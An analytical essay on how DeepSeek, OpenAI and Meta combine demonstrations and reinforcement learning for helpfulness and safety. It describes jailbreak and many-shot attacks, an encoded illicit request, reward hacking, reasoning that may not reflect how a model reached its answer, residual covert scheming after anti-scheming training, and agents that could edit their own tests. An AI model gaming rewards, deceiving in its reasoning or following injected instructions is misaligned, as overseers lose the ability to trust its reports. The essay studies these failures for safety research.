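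DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The model scores one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Its score also covers the chain of thought, while the helpfulness model's score focuses on the final answer. During RL, each general request is classed as either helpfulness or safety, and only the corresponding model scores the answer.

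The last stage raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. AIME rose by less than 2 points, and DeepSeek says the earlier training had left little to gain there. The last stage included general requests only in its final 400 steps, so if the batch size stayed at 512, no more than about 205,000 sampled answers received preference rewards. That is very few for such large gains, but Guo and colleagues give no scores from just before those 400 steps, so the preceding 1,300 steps of reasoning RL may also have contributed.

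The two benchmarks may also exaggerate how much better people would find the answers. Both use a language model as judge, and DeepSeek used ArenaHard's judging prompt to label the pairs for its reward model, so R1's training closely resembled the test. There is some human evidence that the answers were good. A week after release, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. But DeepSeek did not enter Dev3, so the votes don't measure how much the last stage added.

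DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps because it found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. Its supplement plots one run of about 700 steps in which the helpfulness reward rises while accuracy on Codeforces programming problems falls. This is good evidence that the training hurt the model's programming skill, but weaker evidence of reward hacking, because the answers could also have become more helpful. To find out, DeepSeek would have needed people to rate answers from early and late in the run. The plot also doesn't show why 400 steps was a better limit than 300 or 500.

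### Safety after the last stage

DeepSeek published safety results only for the finished R1, so readers can't tell from them what the demonstrations or the safety reward contributed. On 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek combined the questions with a set of 2,232 jailbreak prompts (instructions designed to get around a model's safety training), the unsafe share rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3.

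On HarmBench, another safety test, R1 scored 35% with its chain of thought visible and 58% with it hidden, which means much of the unsafe material was in the reasoning. DeepSeek says R1 did especially badly on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. The safety reward model had evaluated the chain of thought during RL, but unsafe material still appeared there.

In DeepSeek's own service, V3 acts as a filter that checks suspicious conversations against a list of safety standards and can have the answer withdrawn. With this filter, the share of R1's responses to jailbreak prompts that were unsafe fell to 4.3%, though the service also rejected 87% of those requests. Anyone who runs the published weights without such a filter relies only on the model's training for safety.

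R1 is thus a clear case of RL with a safety reward failing to produce robust application. It is weaker evidence about whether such RL can do so, because the safety reward was used for at most 400 steps, alongside a helpfulness reward. A better test would need the shares of unsafe responses from Dev3, the checkpoint before the safety reward was applied.

### Do human demonstrations limit exploration?

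Guo and colleagues skipped SFT for R1-Zero because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. In their supplement, they go further and say the study demonstrates that SFT may impede exploration. Yet they began R1's training with SFT and conclude that both SFT and reinforcement learning are indispensable.

These positions can be reconciled because DeepSeek's complaint is mostly about what people write. Published solutions tend to present a finished argument and leave out the false starts, checks and corrections that a model could usefully learn. The cold start avoided this problem by using R1-Zero's reasoning with its reflection and verification left in, so it is consistent with the narrow claim that polished human solutions make poor demonstrations of reasoning.

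But DeepSeek did not test even the narrow claim. A test would require two RL runs from the same base model with equal compute, one of them after SFT on human-written solutions. Neither R1-Zero nor R1 had such a stage. If demonstrations narrowed the search, R1-Zero would be expected to lead Dev2 in mathematics, as it does, but the language reward and the shorter training would also be expected to produce that lead. Dev2's lead in programming is evidence against such narrowing.

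SFT does not seem to hold reasoning back in general. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model made by Alibaba, and reached 47.0% on AIME. SFT on R1's 800,000 examples took the same base model to 72.6% without any RL. The comparison was unequal because the second model learned from a much stronger teacher, but it does show that a model can gain more from good demonstrations than from its own exploration.

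DeepSeek divided the work between demonstrations and RL by whether it could check the answers, rather than between format and robustness as in the common account. Where it had a verifier, it ran RL for a long time and turned the best results into demonstrations. For writing and open-ended questions, where it had no reliable reward, it relied on supervised data and added only a few hundred steps of RL.

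### DeepSeek's later recipe

The Nature article of September 2025 describes the same four stages as the original release. By June 2026 DeepSeek had changed the overall plan but kept SFT before RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks, instruction following and other domains. Each expert starts with SFT on examples from its domain, followed by GRPO with reward models designed for that domain.

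DeepSeek then combines the experts by on-policy distillation. A single student model writes its own answers, and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of the expert teachers. R1's second round of SFT also passed on skills acquired through RL, but it used a fixed set of finished answers. V4's student gets guidance on every token it writes, including its mistakes, instead of one score for the whole answer.

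## Teaching a written specification in deliberative alignment

DeepSeek trained R1's safety reward model on answers labelled safe or unsafe, but it never taught R1 the guidelines behind the labels. OpenAI argues that learning rules indirectly causes many safety failures. A model that has to infer a rule from labelled examples needs a lot of data and often gets the rule's boundary wrong. Most models also have to answer immediately, even in difficult cases. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, addresses both problems by training a model on chains of thought that cite written safety rules and apply them to the user's request.

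People write the rules, and models write all the reasoning and answers used in training. OpenAI expects model-written training data to matter more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to label the models' answers. The company reserves human experts for evaluation.

### Writing the demonstrations

Like Anthropic in Constitutional AI, OpenAI starts with a model that it has trained only to be helpful, in this case a reasoning model. The model can reason about a difficult request but has not yet been trained to refuse one.

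OpenAI illustrates the method with a request that the finished o1 model refused. The user writes in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. In the encoded message, the user asks for an untraceable payment method for a porn site, so that the police can't find the owner. The user also tells the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. Suppose OpenAI's training data contained a request like this one.

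Each training prompt has a safety category label. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper on OpenAI's later safety training, gives illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy as examples. The category determines which written specification of safe and unsafe answers OpenAI uses. For the encoded request, OpenAI would use the one on illicit wrongdoing. OpenAI puts the specification in the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's message, and the helpful model writes a chain of thought and an answer.

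In a good sample, the model decodes the message, finds the rule against helping people break the law, recognizes the code as a trick and refuses. In a bad one, it might treat the message as a puzzle and recommend a payment method. A judge with access to the same specification rates the samples, and OpenAI discards those with low ratings.

### Removing the specification

OpenAI then deletes the specification from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the helpful model on the rest. This is context distillation, the technique Anthropic had used in its earlier assistants. Write $s$ for the specification, $x$ for the request, $c$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the answer. Leaving the filter aside, the loss is

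$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,y)\sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s,x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c,y \mid x)\big].$$

The helpful model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is given the specification when it writes the example, but the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, is given only the request. The loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ responds without the specification exactly as $\pi_{\text{base}}$ did with it. For the encoded request, $\pi_\theta$ has to produce the passage about illegal activity from memory.

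The deployed model also has to recognize which rules apply. The helpful model received the right category's rules in its prompt, but the deployed model gets no category label. OpenAI could put all its policies in every prompt, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, point out that this would slow every answer and that the model might still miss the relevant policy.

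Filtering can make the demonstrations better than the helpful model's usual output. Suppose 80% of its samples follow the specification, and the judge accepts 95% of those and 10% of the others. Out of 100 samples, OpenAI would keep 76 good ones and 2 bad ones, so about 97% of the training examples would be good. But the judge would have wrongly accepted the 2 bad ones, and if its errors are systematic, RL with the same judge will reward similar outputs.

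### The same judge as a source of reward

In the RL stage, the model answers safety prompts without seeing the specification, and the judge, which still has it, scores the answers. If the model refuses the encoded request in most of its samples but recommends a payment method in one, the judge gives that answer a low score, and training makes both the answer and the reasoning that led to it less likely. SFT could not have penalized this answer because it used only approved ones.

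Accounts of the method differ on whether the judge also scores the chain of thought during RL. *LLMs之o3*, a Chinese commentary that reprints the introduction to OpenAI's paper, describes the judge as scoring both the reasoning and the answer. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that OpenAI selects for good reasoning when it filters the SFT data but avoids doing so in RL. Alexander's account better fits the paper's introduction, which calls the RL stage "outcome-based".

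Alexander uses a story to explain the danger of grading a model's reasoning. A history teacher asked pupils for a graded "reflection" on how they had done their homework, and they all wrote that they had sought out primary sources when they had used Wikipedia. A model could likewise learn to write reasoning that the judge scores highly but that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Alexander thinks this is less of a worry for current models because they reason less well without a chain of thought and so depend on what they write in it.

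OpenAI's RL stage rewards the answer and leaves the reasoning ungraded, so a model that refuses the encoded request for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that refuses for a good reason. OpenAI wants its models to be "right for the right reasons", but they have to learn those reasons mostly from the demonstrations.

### What the supervised stage teaches

SFT on these examples could teach the model what the rules say, a habit of consulting them, or just the style of an approved answer. OpenAI says the model learns the content of the specifications and how to reason about them. Its published examples support some parts of that claim better than others.

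The habit of consulting the policy is the easiest to see. After decoding the request about the porn site, o1 writes "Let's check the policy", concludes that the user wants help breaking the law, and refuses. An ordinary assistant might also refuse, but would be unlikely to begin by consulting a policy that is not in its prompt.

o1 refuses in a single sentence, which OpenAI says follows its guidelines for hard refusals. This doesn't show that o1 knows the guidelines, because it could have learned the style by imitating answers that followed them.

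There is less evidence that the model remembers the content of the rules. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, o3 refuses a request after writing out, in quotation marks, a rule against instructions that help people make or use weapons. It may have recalled OpenAI's text, but it could also have composed the rule from general knowledge of what AI companies forbid. A better test would add a provision that nobody could guess to the specification, then check whether the trained model could state and follow it.

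Knowing a rule is also of little use if the model doesn't consult it. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but the first read like an engineering exercise and the second more like a request for instructions. o3 answered the first in full, and the published excerpt of its reasoning goes straight to the technical details without mentioning any policy. For the second, it cited the rule on weapons and refused. Yuan and colleagues blame the training, which taught o3 to refuse according to the user's apparent intent. Apparent intent seems to have determined whether o3 checked the rules, too.

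Research outside OpenAI gives further reason to doubt that most of the benefit comes from the text of the rules. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) found no benefit from putting safety rules directly into the training data. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, by Jin, Wu and colleagues, found that detailed codes of rules made open models safer only inconsistently and made them less helpful, while illustrative cases generalized better. Open models usually reason less well than OpenAI's, so they may make less use of a long code of rules.

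### The results and the ablation

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two public benchmarks. StrongREJECT combines harmful requests with jailbreaks, and OpenAI's score counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request. XSTest checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. A model could get a perfect score on StrongREJECT by refusing everything and on XSTest by refusing nothing, so the two scores are most informative together. o1 had a better combination of scores than any of the other models. OpenAI also reports that o1 scored near the maximum on many of the company's hardest internal tests, and that the training generalized well to unfamiliar safety scenarios.

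These comparisons don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. GPT-4o answers without a long chain of thought, so o1 might have done better simply because it uses one. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that o1 does somewhat better when it can use more compute to answer. He adds that people developed the jailbreaks in these tests against models without deliberative alignment, and he expects new ones that target o1's chain of thought. Alexander observes that o1 scored only about 95% even on the existing tests.

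The ablation gives more direct evidence of how SFT and RL divide the work. It removes parts of the method to find out what each contributes, comparing SFT alone, RL alone and both together. OpenAI concludes that process supervision, which trains the model on the chain of thought itself during SFT, "provides a strong prior", meaning an initial tendency to reason about the rules before answering. It also concludes that outcome-based RL refines the safety reasoning.

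OpenAI concludes that the model starts learning to apply the rules during SFT, because every demonstration contains a rule and its application to a particular request, and that RL then improves this reasoning. In the common account, demonstrations teach the rules and RL teaches the model to apply them. Yuan and colleagues, four of whom also worked on deliberative alignment, similarly say that the model internalizes the application of the policy during the supervised stage, before RL begins.

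The conclusion does not establish whether RL makes the model more robust, because better reasoning could mean fewer mistakes on familiar kinds of request, better handling of unfamiliar attacks, or both. A strong prior also does not imply that the demonstrations were necessary, since RL might have reached similar behaviour more slowly without them.

### How new the method is

OpenAI calls deliberative alignment the first method to teach a model the text of its safety specifications directly and train it to reason about them before answering. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan disputes how new this is, arguing that the core idea is the same as Constitutional AI's. Boaz Barak, who helped develop the method, counters that the model itself now knows the rules and reasons about them.

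Chan's argument is strongest on the training data, which both Anthropic and OpenAI generated with written rules in the prompt. Barak's reply is about what the trained model learns to do. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI kept the reasoning in its demonstrations, so it trained a different behaviour by giving its model examples of how to get from a principle to a decision.

It is harder to say how much that difference contributes to safety. A developer could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same requests and answers, one with reasoning that cites the specification and the other with equally careful reasoning that never mentions it. If both resisted jailbreaks equally well, the benefit would come from thinking before answering, not from knowledge of the rules.

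Other researchers were working along similar lines. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), which appeared a month before OpenAI's paper, describes tests of o1 followed by attempts to make open models safer. Even simple measures that encouraged a model to evaluate the user's request critically brought substantial improvements. But OpenAI had already trained o1 by then, and encouraging critical thought is different from teaching a particular set of rules. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* credits OpenAI with being the first to use context distillation to produce detailed reasoning data about safety rules, a narrower claim that seems easier to defend.

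### Right rules and right aims

Mowshowitz accepts that deliberative alignment works well against jailbreaks, and writes that o1's results were better than expected, but objects to relying on it as the main way to align more capable models. Training a model to follow rules does not ensure that the rules are right or that the model follows them as their authors would want. A capable model might keep to the wording of every rule and still pursue a goal through deception that the rules did not forbid. Mowshowitz compares the method to telling someone to slow down and consult the manual, which helps only if the person shares the manual's purpose and the manual is right.

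The concern is partly a response to OpenAI's ambitions. The Decoder quotes OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba as saying the work "may apply to AGI and beyond", meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level.

OpenAI's best reply is that learning to follow the current policies precisely is good preparation for following later ones. The company expects its rules to change, and a method that makes models follow any written policy would let it correct bad rules once it finds them. This is a good answer to the worry about rules, as long as people notice the mistakes in time, but a weaker one to the worry about aims. OpenAI warns that more advanced models might develop goals their developers did not intend, and says it is studying how to detect deception in chains of thought.

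Developers can also write rules against deception into the specification. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that training o3 and o4-mini on such a specification greatly reduced covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

Mowshowitz also worries about OpenAI using a model to judge a model's answers, with no human feedback inside the training loop. Human evaluators check the results afterwards, but Mowshowitz doubts that they would catch problems that other safety methods miss. Alexander is less troubled. He compares the method to the occultist Aleister Crowley's attempt to stop saying "I" by cutting himself with a razor at every lapse. Crowley could train himself this way because he could easily tell when he had broken the rule. A model that understands a safety rule can likewise recognize violations that it would still commit without further training.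 The analogy works best for clear rules, because a judge can easily misread a vague one.

Alexander thinks the method's success makes it more important to decide what the specification should contain. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command. At the time of Alexander's post, a model followed the document first, then the developer who had built a product on the model, and then the user. Pepsi could restrict a customer service bot to questions about Pepsi, but could not make it write erotica. Alexander asks who should come first in the chain when AI systems do much of the work of the economy and the military. If a model puts its company's chief executive first, making it follow its specification more reliably also gives that person more power.

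A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post points out that a rule may forbid an outcome but not cover cases where an action has a small chance of causing it, or where every available action breaks some rule. The model must then use its own judgement, or the developer must write further rules for each kind of conflict.

### Safe completions: from refusals to safe answers

OpenAI's next major change to the method, in 2025, addressed the kind of mistake o3 made on the pyrotechnics question. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user seems to mean harm. This matters most for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. For example, a student and an attacker might ask the same question about a virus, and a general explanation could be safe to give both of them even if detailed instructions would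 not be.

OpenAI still makes the demonstrations by context distillation and uses a judge to filter out unsafe answers. The earlier instructions had the model decide whether to comply or refuse, but the new ones offer three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that gives only general guidance, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit wrongdoing, which now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier rather than on whether the user is asking for instructions. For example, a model may now describe common methods of car theft in broad terms, but it should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

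The larger change is in RL. One reward model scores the final answer's safety, $s$, and another its helpfulness, $h$, each from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

An answer can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives. For example, a bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with useful alternatives might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. A complete but clearly dangerous answer would score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. If OpenAI averaged the two scores instead, the dangerous answer would get 0.5, almost as much as the bare refusal's 0.55.

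Multiplying the two scores still lets the model trade some safety for more helpfulness. A very helpful answer with a minor violation, scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, would earn 0.8, more than the safe refusal's 0.7. How strictly the model follows the rules therefore depends on how sharply the safety score drops for borderline answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two models that resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe as the refusal-trained model on openly malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious requests, its answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a plain refusal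 the lowest mark and rewards the alternatives that safe-completion training encourages.

The human ratings are better evidence, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy and applied their own idea of safety. Three to five people compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The table also includes OpenAI's comparison of o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version. Reviewers could call a tie on helpfulness, so those figures do not add up to 100%.

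| Comparison | Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But o3 and GPT-5 differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled experiment better shows what the new method contributed. In that experiment, the new method most clearly improved helpfulness, while safety was about the same or somewhat better.

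The controlled experiment does not show whether the demonstrations or the reward caused the difference, because OpenAI changed both. Yuan and colleagues describe RL as the main intervention and SFT as the source of the initial behaviour. In their design, the demonstrations introduce the new kinds of response, and the model learns from the reward how much help it can give within the rules.

### From rules to judgement

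OpenAI has since used RL more broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including in domains outside the training data, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This suggests that RL can teach general dispositions as well as compliance with particular rules. To tell whether RL itself was responsible, one would also need to know how far SFT on good answers to the same scenarios would generalize.

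The Model Spec has moved in a similar direction. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five broad values and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI kept firm boundaries but left more to the model's judgement in cases the instructions don't cover, reasoning that more capable models need such judgement.

Deliberative alignment is harder to apply in its original form when no rule settles a case. A demonstration then has to show how to weigh one value against another, and the judge has to decide whether the model weighed them well. In the encoded request, by contrast, o1 could find a rule that settled the matter, and the judge could check the answer against it. OpenAI says it is exploring training methods that teach models why its principles matter.

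## Judged selection without online reinforcement learning in Llama 3

In Llama 3, the family of open models that Meta released in 2024, scorers only helped select training data, whereas OpenAI uses the same judge to filter demonstrations and to reward answers during RL. Meta post-trained the models in six rounds of SFT and DPO, and no stage rewarded answers as the model produced them during training. Meta did use such a stage for Llama 2, which it trained with rejection sampling followed by PPO, according to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. Llama 3 therefore helps show how much a developer can achieve by picking good answers and training a model to imitate them.

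### One prompt through a round

Each round begins with human annotators holding conversations with Meta's latest models, with two different models answering at each turn. Suppose an annotator asks for a packing list for a week in Iceland, in at most 100 words. One answer is 180 words long, and the other keeps to the limit but leaves out a waterproof jacket. The annotator marks the shorter answer as "better", the second-highest of four grades of preference, and then edits it to add the jacket. Meta now has three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the preferred one second and the rejected one last.

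Meta trains a reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, leaving out those where the annotator saw little difference between the answers. The best model from the previous round then writes 10 to 30 new answers to the same packing-list prompt, the reward model scores them, and Meta keeps the highest-scoring one.

Meta uses that answer as a demonstration, mixing it with other data and fine-tuning the pretrained model on the mixture. For its largest models, this takes 8,500 to 9,000 steps. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, but no person wrote the packing list that the model learns to reproduce. The annotator influenced the list only through the comparisons that trained the reward model.

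The DPO stage reuses the pairs of answers that annotators compared. It relies mostly on the newest pairs, because they come from models that resemble the one in training. In the next round, the improved models answer the annotators' prompts, which Meta makes harder as the models get better.

### Where the demonstrations come from

Besides these selected answers, Meta used synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. The table shows the subjects of the human comparisons and the SFT examples side by side, excluding safety data.

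| Subject | Share of human comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Exam-like questions | – | 8.1% |
| Long documents | – | 0.1% |

Code and reasoning make up a much larger share of the SFT data than of the comparisons. Meta could produce examples in these subjects in bulk and check many of them with programs. It generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. For about a million of them, Llama 3 wrote a solution and tests, ran both, and revised its work when something failed. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. But the tests were a weaker check than a fixed verifier because the model could respond to a failure by changing the test.

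Meta introduced these checks after an instructive failure. Its smaller models improved when they trained on answers from a larger one, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect no gain. If a model trains on an unselected sample of its own answers, the average push on its parameters is initially

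$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The training updates towards different answers cancel out, leaving only noise from the finite sample. Anything useful the model learns has to come from whatever determines which answers are kept or how they are corrected. That is the reward model in the packing-list example and the tests in the coding examples.

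Meta also filtered the SFT data for quality. It kept an example if its reward model scored it in the top quarter or if Llama 3, acting as a judge, gave it the maximum score. The two scores often conflicted, and keeping examples that met either criterion found more of the good ones in Meta's internal test. For code, Llama 3 gave each answer a point if it was correct and another if its style was good, and Meta kept only answers with both points. This stricter filter initially lowered benchmark scores because it removed too many hard problems, so Meta revised answers to the hardest ones until they passed.

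Some of the data came from outside the model. Existing datasets rewritten as dialogues made up 44.2% of the multilingual SFT examples, while only 18.8% came from rejection sampling. Meta relied on human preferences and edits for tool use because rejection sampling brought no gains.

Meta held that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows", and it did not use demonstrations to teach Llama 3 new facts. It had the model write questions about passages from the pretraining data, answer them several times, and judge the answers against the passages. Where the model kept giving confident-sounding wrong answers, Meta used Llama 3 to write a refusal and added it to the training data, to teach the model when to admit ignorance.

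### How close selection comes to reward

SFT on the best of 20 answers is almost a form of RL. It has the same effect as giving the chosen answer a reward of 1 and the other 19 a reward of 0, except that an older model wrote the answers.

Repeating the process makes it more like RL. If SFT worked perfectly, a single answer from the new model would be as good as the best of 20 from the old one. Picking the best of 20 new answers would then match the best of 400 old ones, and a third round would match the best of 8,000. Meta's real gains must have been far smaller, since SFT copies imperfectly, the reward model changes between rounds, and each round fine-tunes the pretrained model on a mixture of data. But the process still makes high-scoring answers more common, as RL does.

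The main difference is how quickly the model gets feedback on its own behaviour. DeepSeek scored fresh answers from R1-Zero at every training step. A Llama 3 model trained for thousands of steps on a fixed dataset, and Meta sampled new answers only between rounds. If the model began to overuse a phrase halfway through SFT, nothing in that stage would discourage it. In early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its data, and used rules to remove or rebalance those examples.

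SFT also ignores the rejected answers, so the model learns nothing from a near miss on the packing list. DPO does make rejected answers less likely, but its pairs come from several models and may include mistakes that the model being trained would never make.

One advantage of slow feedback is that it leaves less room for reward hacking, because the reward model can only choose among answers sampled from an existing model. Picking the best of $K$ answers shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log K - (K-1)/K$, which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 2.4 for 30. Online RL can keep shifting the model towards exploiting any flaw in the reward model for thousands of steps. Several rounds of selection can also add up to a larger shift, but Meta collected new human comparisons in each round and could correct the reward model before using it again.

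### Changes to DPO

Meta ran DPO with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and changed the method in two ways. The first change was to leave formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this conflict made some models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

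It also added a small dose of SFT on the preferred answer $y_c$:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{SFT}}(y_c).$$

Plain DPO can lower the preferred answer's probability as a side effect. The added term grows when this happens, so even Llama 3's preference stage is partly imitation. Meta says the term also helps preserve the desired format.

### Safety: violations against false refusals

Meta tracked two error rates for safety. The violation rate is how often the model breaks a safety policy, and the false refusal rate is how often it turns down a harmless request. To keep both low, Meta combined adversarial prompts with borderline ones, which sound dangerous but aren't. One of its borderline test prompts is a question about how to steal the spotlight from a best friend.

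People contributed more to the safety data than to the rest of the SFT data. Most of it was human-generated and came from outside vendors, and annotators wrote careful responses under Meta's guidelines. The data contained errors and inconsistencies, especially where a policy was subtle, and Meta found that quality mattered more than quantity. Meta used AI tools to help check the annotations and rewrote some older refusals to fit a guideline on tone.

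Meta calls SFT "highly effective" for safety when the balance of adversarial and borderline examples is right. It used a higher share of borderline examples in harder risk areas. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. Larger models were also better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones.

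DPO then used preference pairs for both kinds of prompt to reinforce what the model had learned in SFT. The pairs worked best when the two answers were very different, measured by the angle between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content). Meta gives no safety scores for the model after SFT but before DPO, so its account of each stage's role rests on its experience rather than a published comparison.

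In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds another such request. Meta included SFT examples in which the model responds safely to prompts of this kind. It reports that this effectively neutralized attacks with as many as 256 examples, with little increase in false refusals. SFT can thus teach a model to resist an adversarial attack, at least one that the training data covers.

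Llama 3 did less well on cases its training data didn't cover. Safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so Meta had to collect examples for each one. Meta's testers also found that role play, hypothetical scenarios and slowly escalating conversations could still produce harmful answers. This fits the view that demonstrations generalize poorly, but Meta ran no matching experiment with online RL, which might have had the same gaps.

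Meta also offered Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that screens requests and answers. In English, screening both cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals.

### Why Meta chose DPO and then returned to online RL

Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO, which it found needed less compute for large models and performed better. The advantage was especially clear on IFEval, a test of how well models follow explicit instructions that DeepSeek also used for R1. Meta published no scores for this comparison. The comparison also provides little evidence about long RL runs with verifiers, which DeepSeek showed to be effective in mathematics a few months later.

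By April 2025, Meta had changed its pipeline. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes the "revamped" version as lightweight SFT, then online RL, then lightweight DPO. Meta had found that both SFT and DPO could "over-constrain" a model, which reduced exploration during online RL and lowered accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

SFT concentrates probability on the demonstrated answers. Too much of it probably leaves RL with no differences in reward to learn from, because the model approaches a problem in much the same way every time and its sampled answers all succeed or all fail.

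To keep SFT light, Meta used Llama models as judges to label examples by difficulty. Meta writes in its post that it "removed more than 50% of our data tagged as easy", which could mean half of the easy examples or half of the whole set. A later passage supports the second reading, because it gives the share of SFT data that Meta pruned for Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, as 95%, "as opposed to 50% for smaller models".

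Meta applied the same preference for hard material to RL. It alternated between training Llama 4 Maverick, its main assistant model, and using the current version to discard prompts that had become too easy. For Behemoth, it also dropped prompts with zero advantage. It varied the system instructions during RL so that the model would keep following instructions while it learned to reason. R1-Zero, trained without such a measure, had become worse at following instructions.

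Meta gives no scores for heavy and light SFT, and it made the examples harder as well as fewer, so either change could have caused the improvement. Separating the two effects would take experiments that vary only the amount of SFT before RL.

The Llama 4 result doesn't prove that Meta was wrong to choose DPO for Llama 3. DPO had beaten PPO mainly on following instructions, whereas heavy SFT and DPO hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta also kept DPO as a final step for Llama 4, to fix "corner cases" in response quality, but changed its view of which stage should contribute most.

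### Meta's later models

Meta has since replaced Llama with a family called Muse and has published less about how it trains the largest models. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes large-scale RL after pretraining but doesn't say where SFT or DPO fits in. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions extra safety post-training for the downloadable version, without listing its stages.

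In the Muse Spark announcement, Meta reports that as RL went on, the model improved both at solving a training problem in one attempt and at solving it at least once in 16. In DeepSeekMath, by contrast, RL did not change the chance of at least one success. Meta takes its result as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less diverse. Single-attempt accuracy also rose on tasks outside the training data, according to Meta, but the 16-attempt result covers only training problems.

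The fullest recipe Meta has published since Llama 4 is in the Muse Glimmer team's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which describes a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on home computers. This model is much smaller than those introduced in *Muse Wonder* (2026), which Meta calls its most capable. The recipe keeps Llama 4's light SFT before online RL. The team trained for only about one pass through each dataset, partly to "maintain entropy", meaning to keep the model's answers varied. The recipe lists no DPO stage.

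Between SFT and RL, the team added on-policy distillation, with the larger Muse Spark as the teacher. This consistently gave better results after RL than going straight from SFT to RL. DeepSeek also used on-policy distillation for V4.

"Light SFT" is a slightly misleading description of this recipe, because many demonstrations now come earlier. Before post-training, Muse Glimmer trained on synthetic reasoning, worked problems and examples of agents using tools. It also spent most of its pretraining learning to match Muse Spark's token probabilities. A short SFT stage may be enough only because the model had already trained on so much similar material.

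For safety, the team used demonstrations to introduce a behaviour and RL to strengthen it. One aim was to stop the agent from following malicious instructions hidden in the web pages or messages it reads. Muse Spark generated examples guided by a written constitution, and the team discarded those in which it followed the injected instructions, refused a legitimate request or failed to finish the task. During RL, Muse Glimmer lost reward for carrying out a planted instruction and gained reward for completing the real task.

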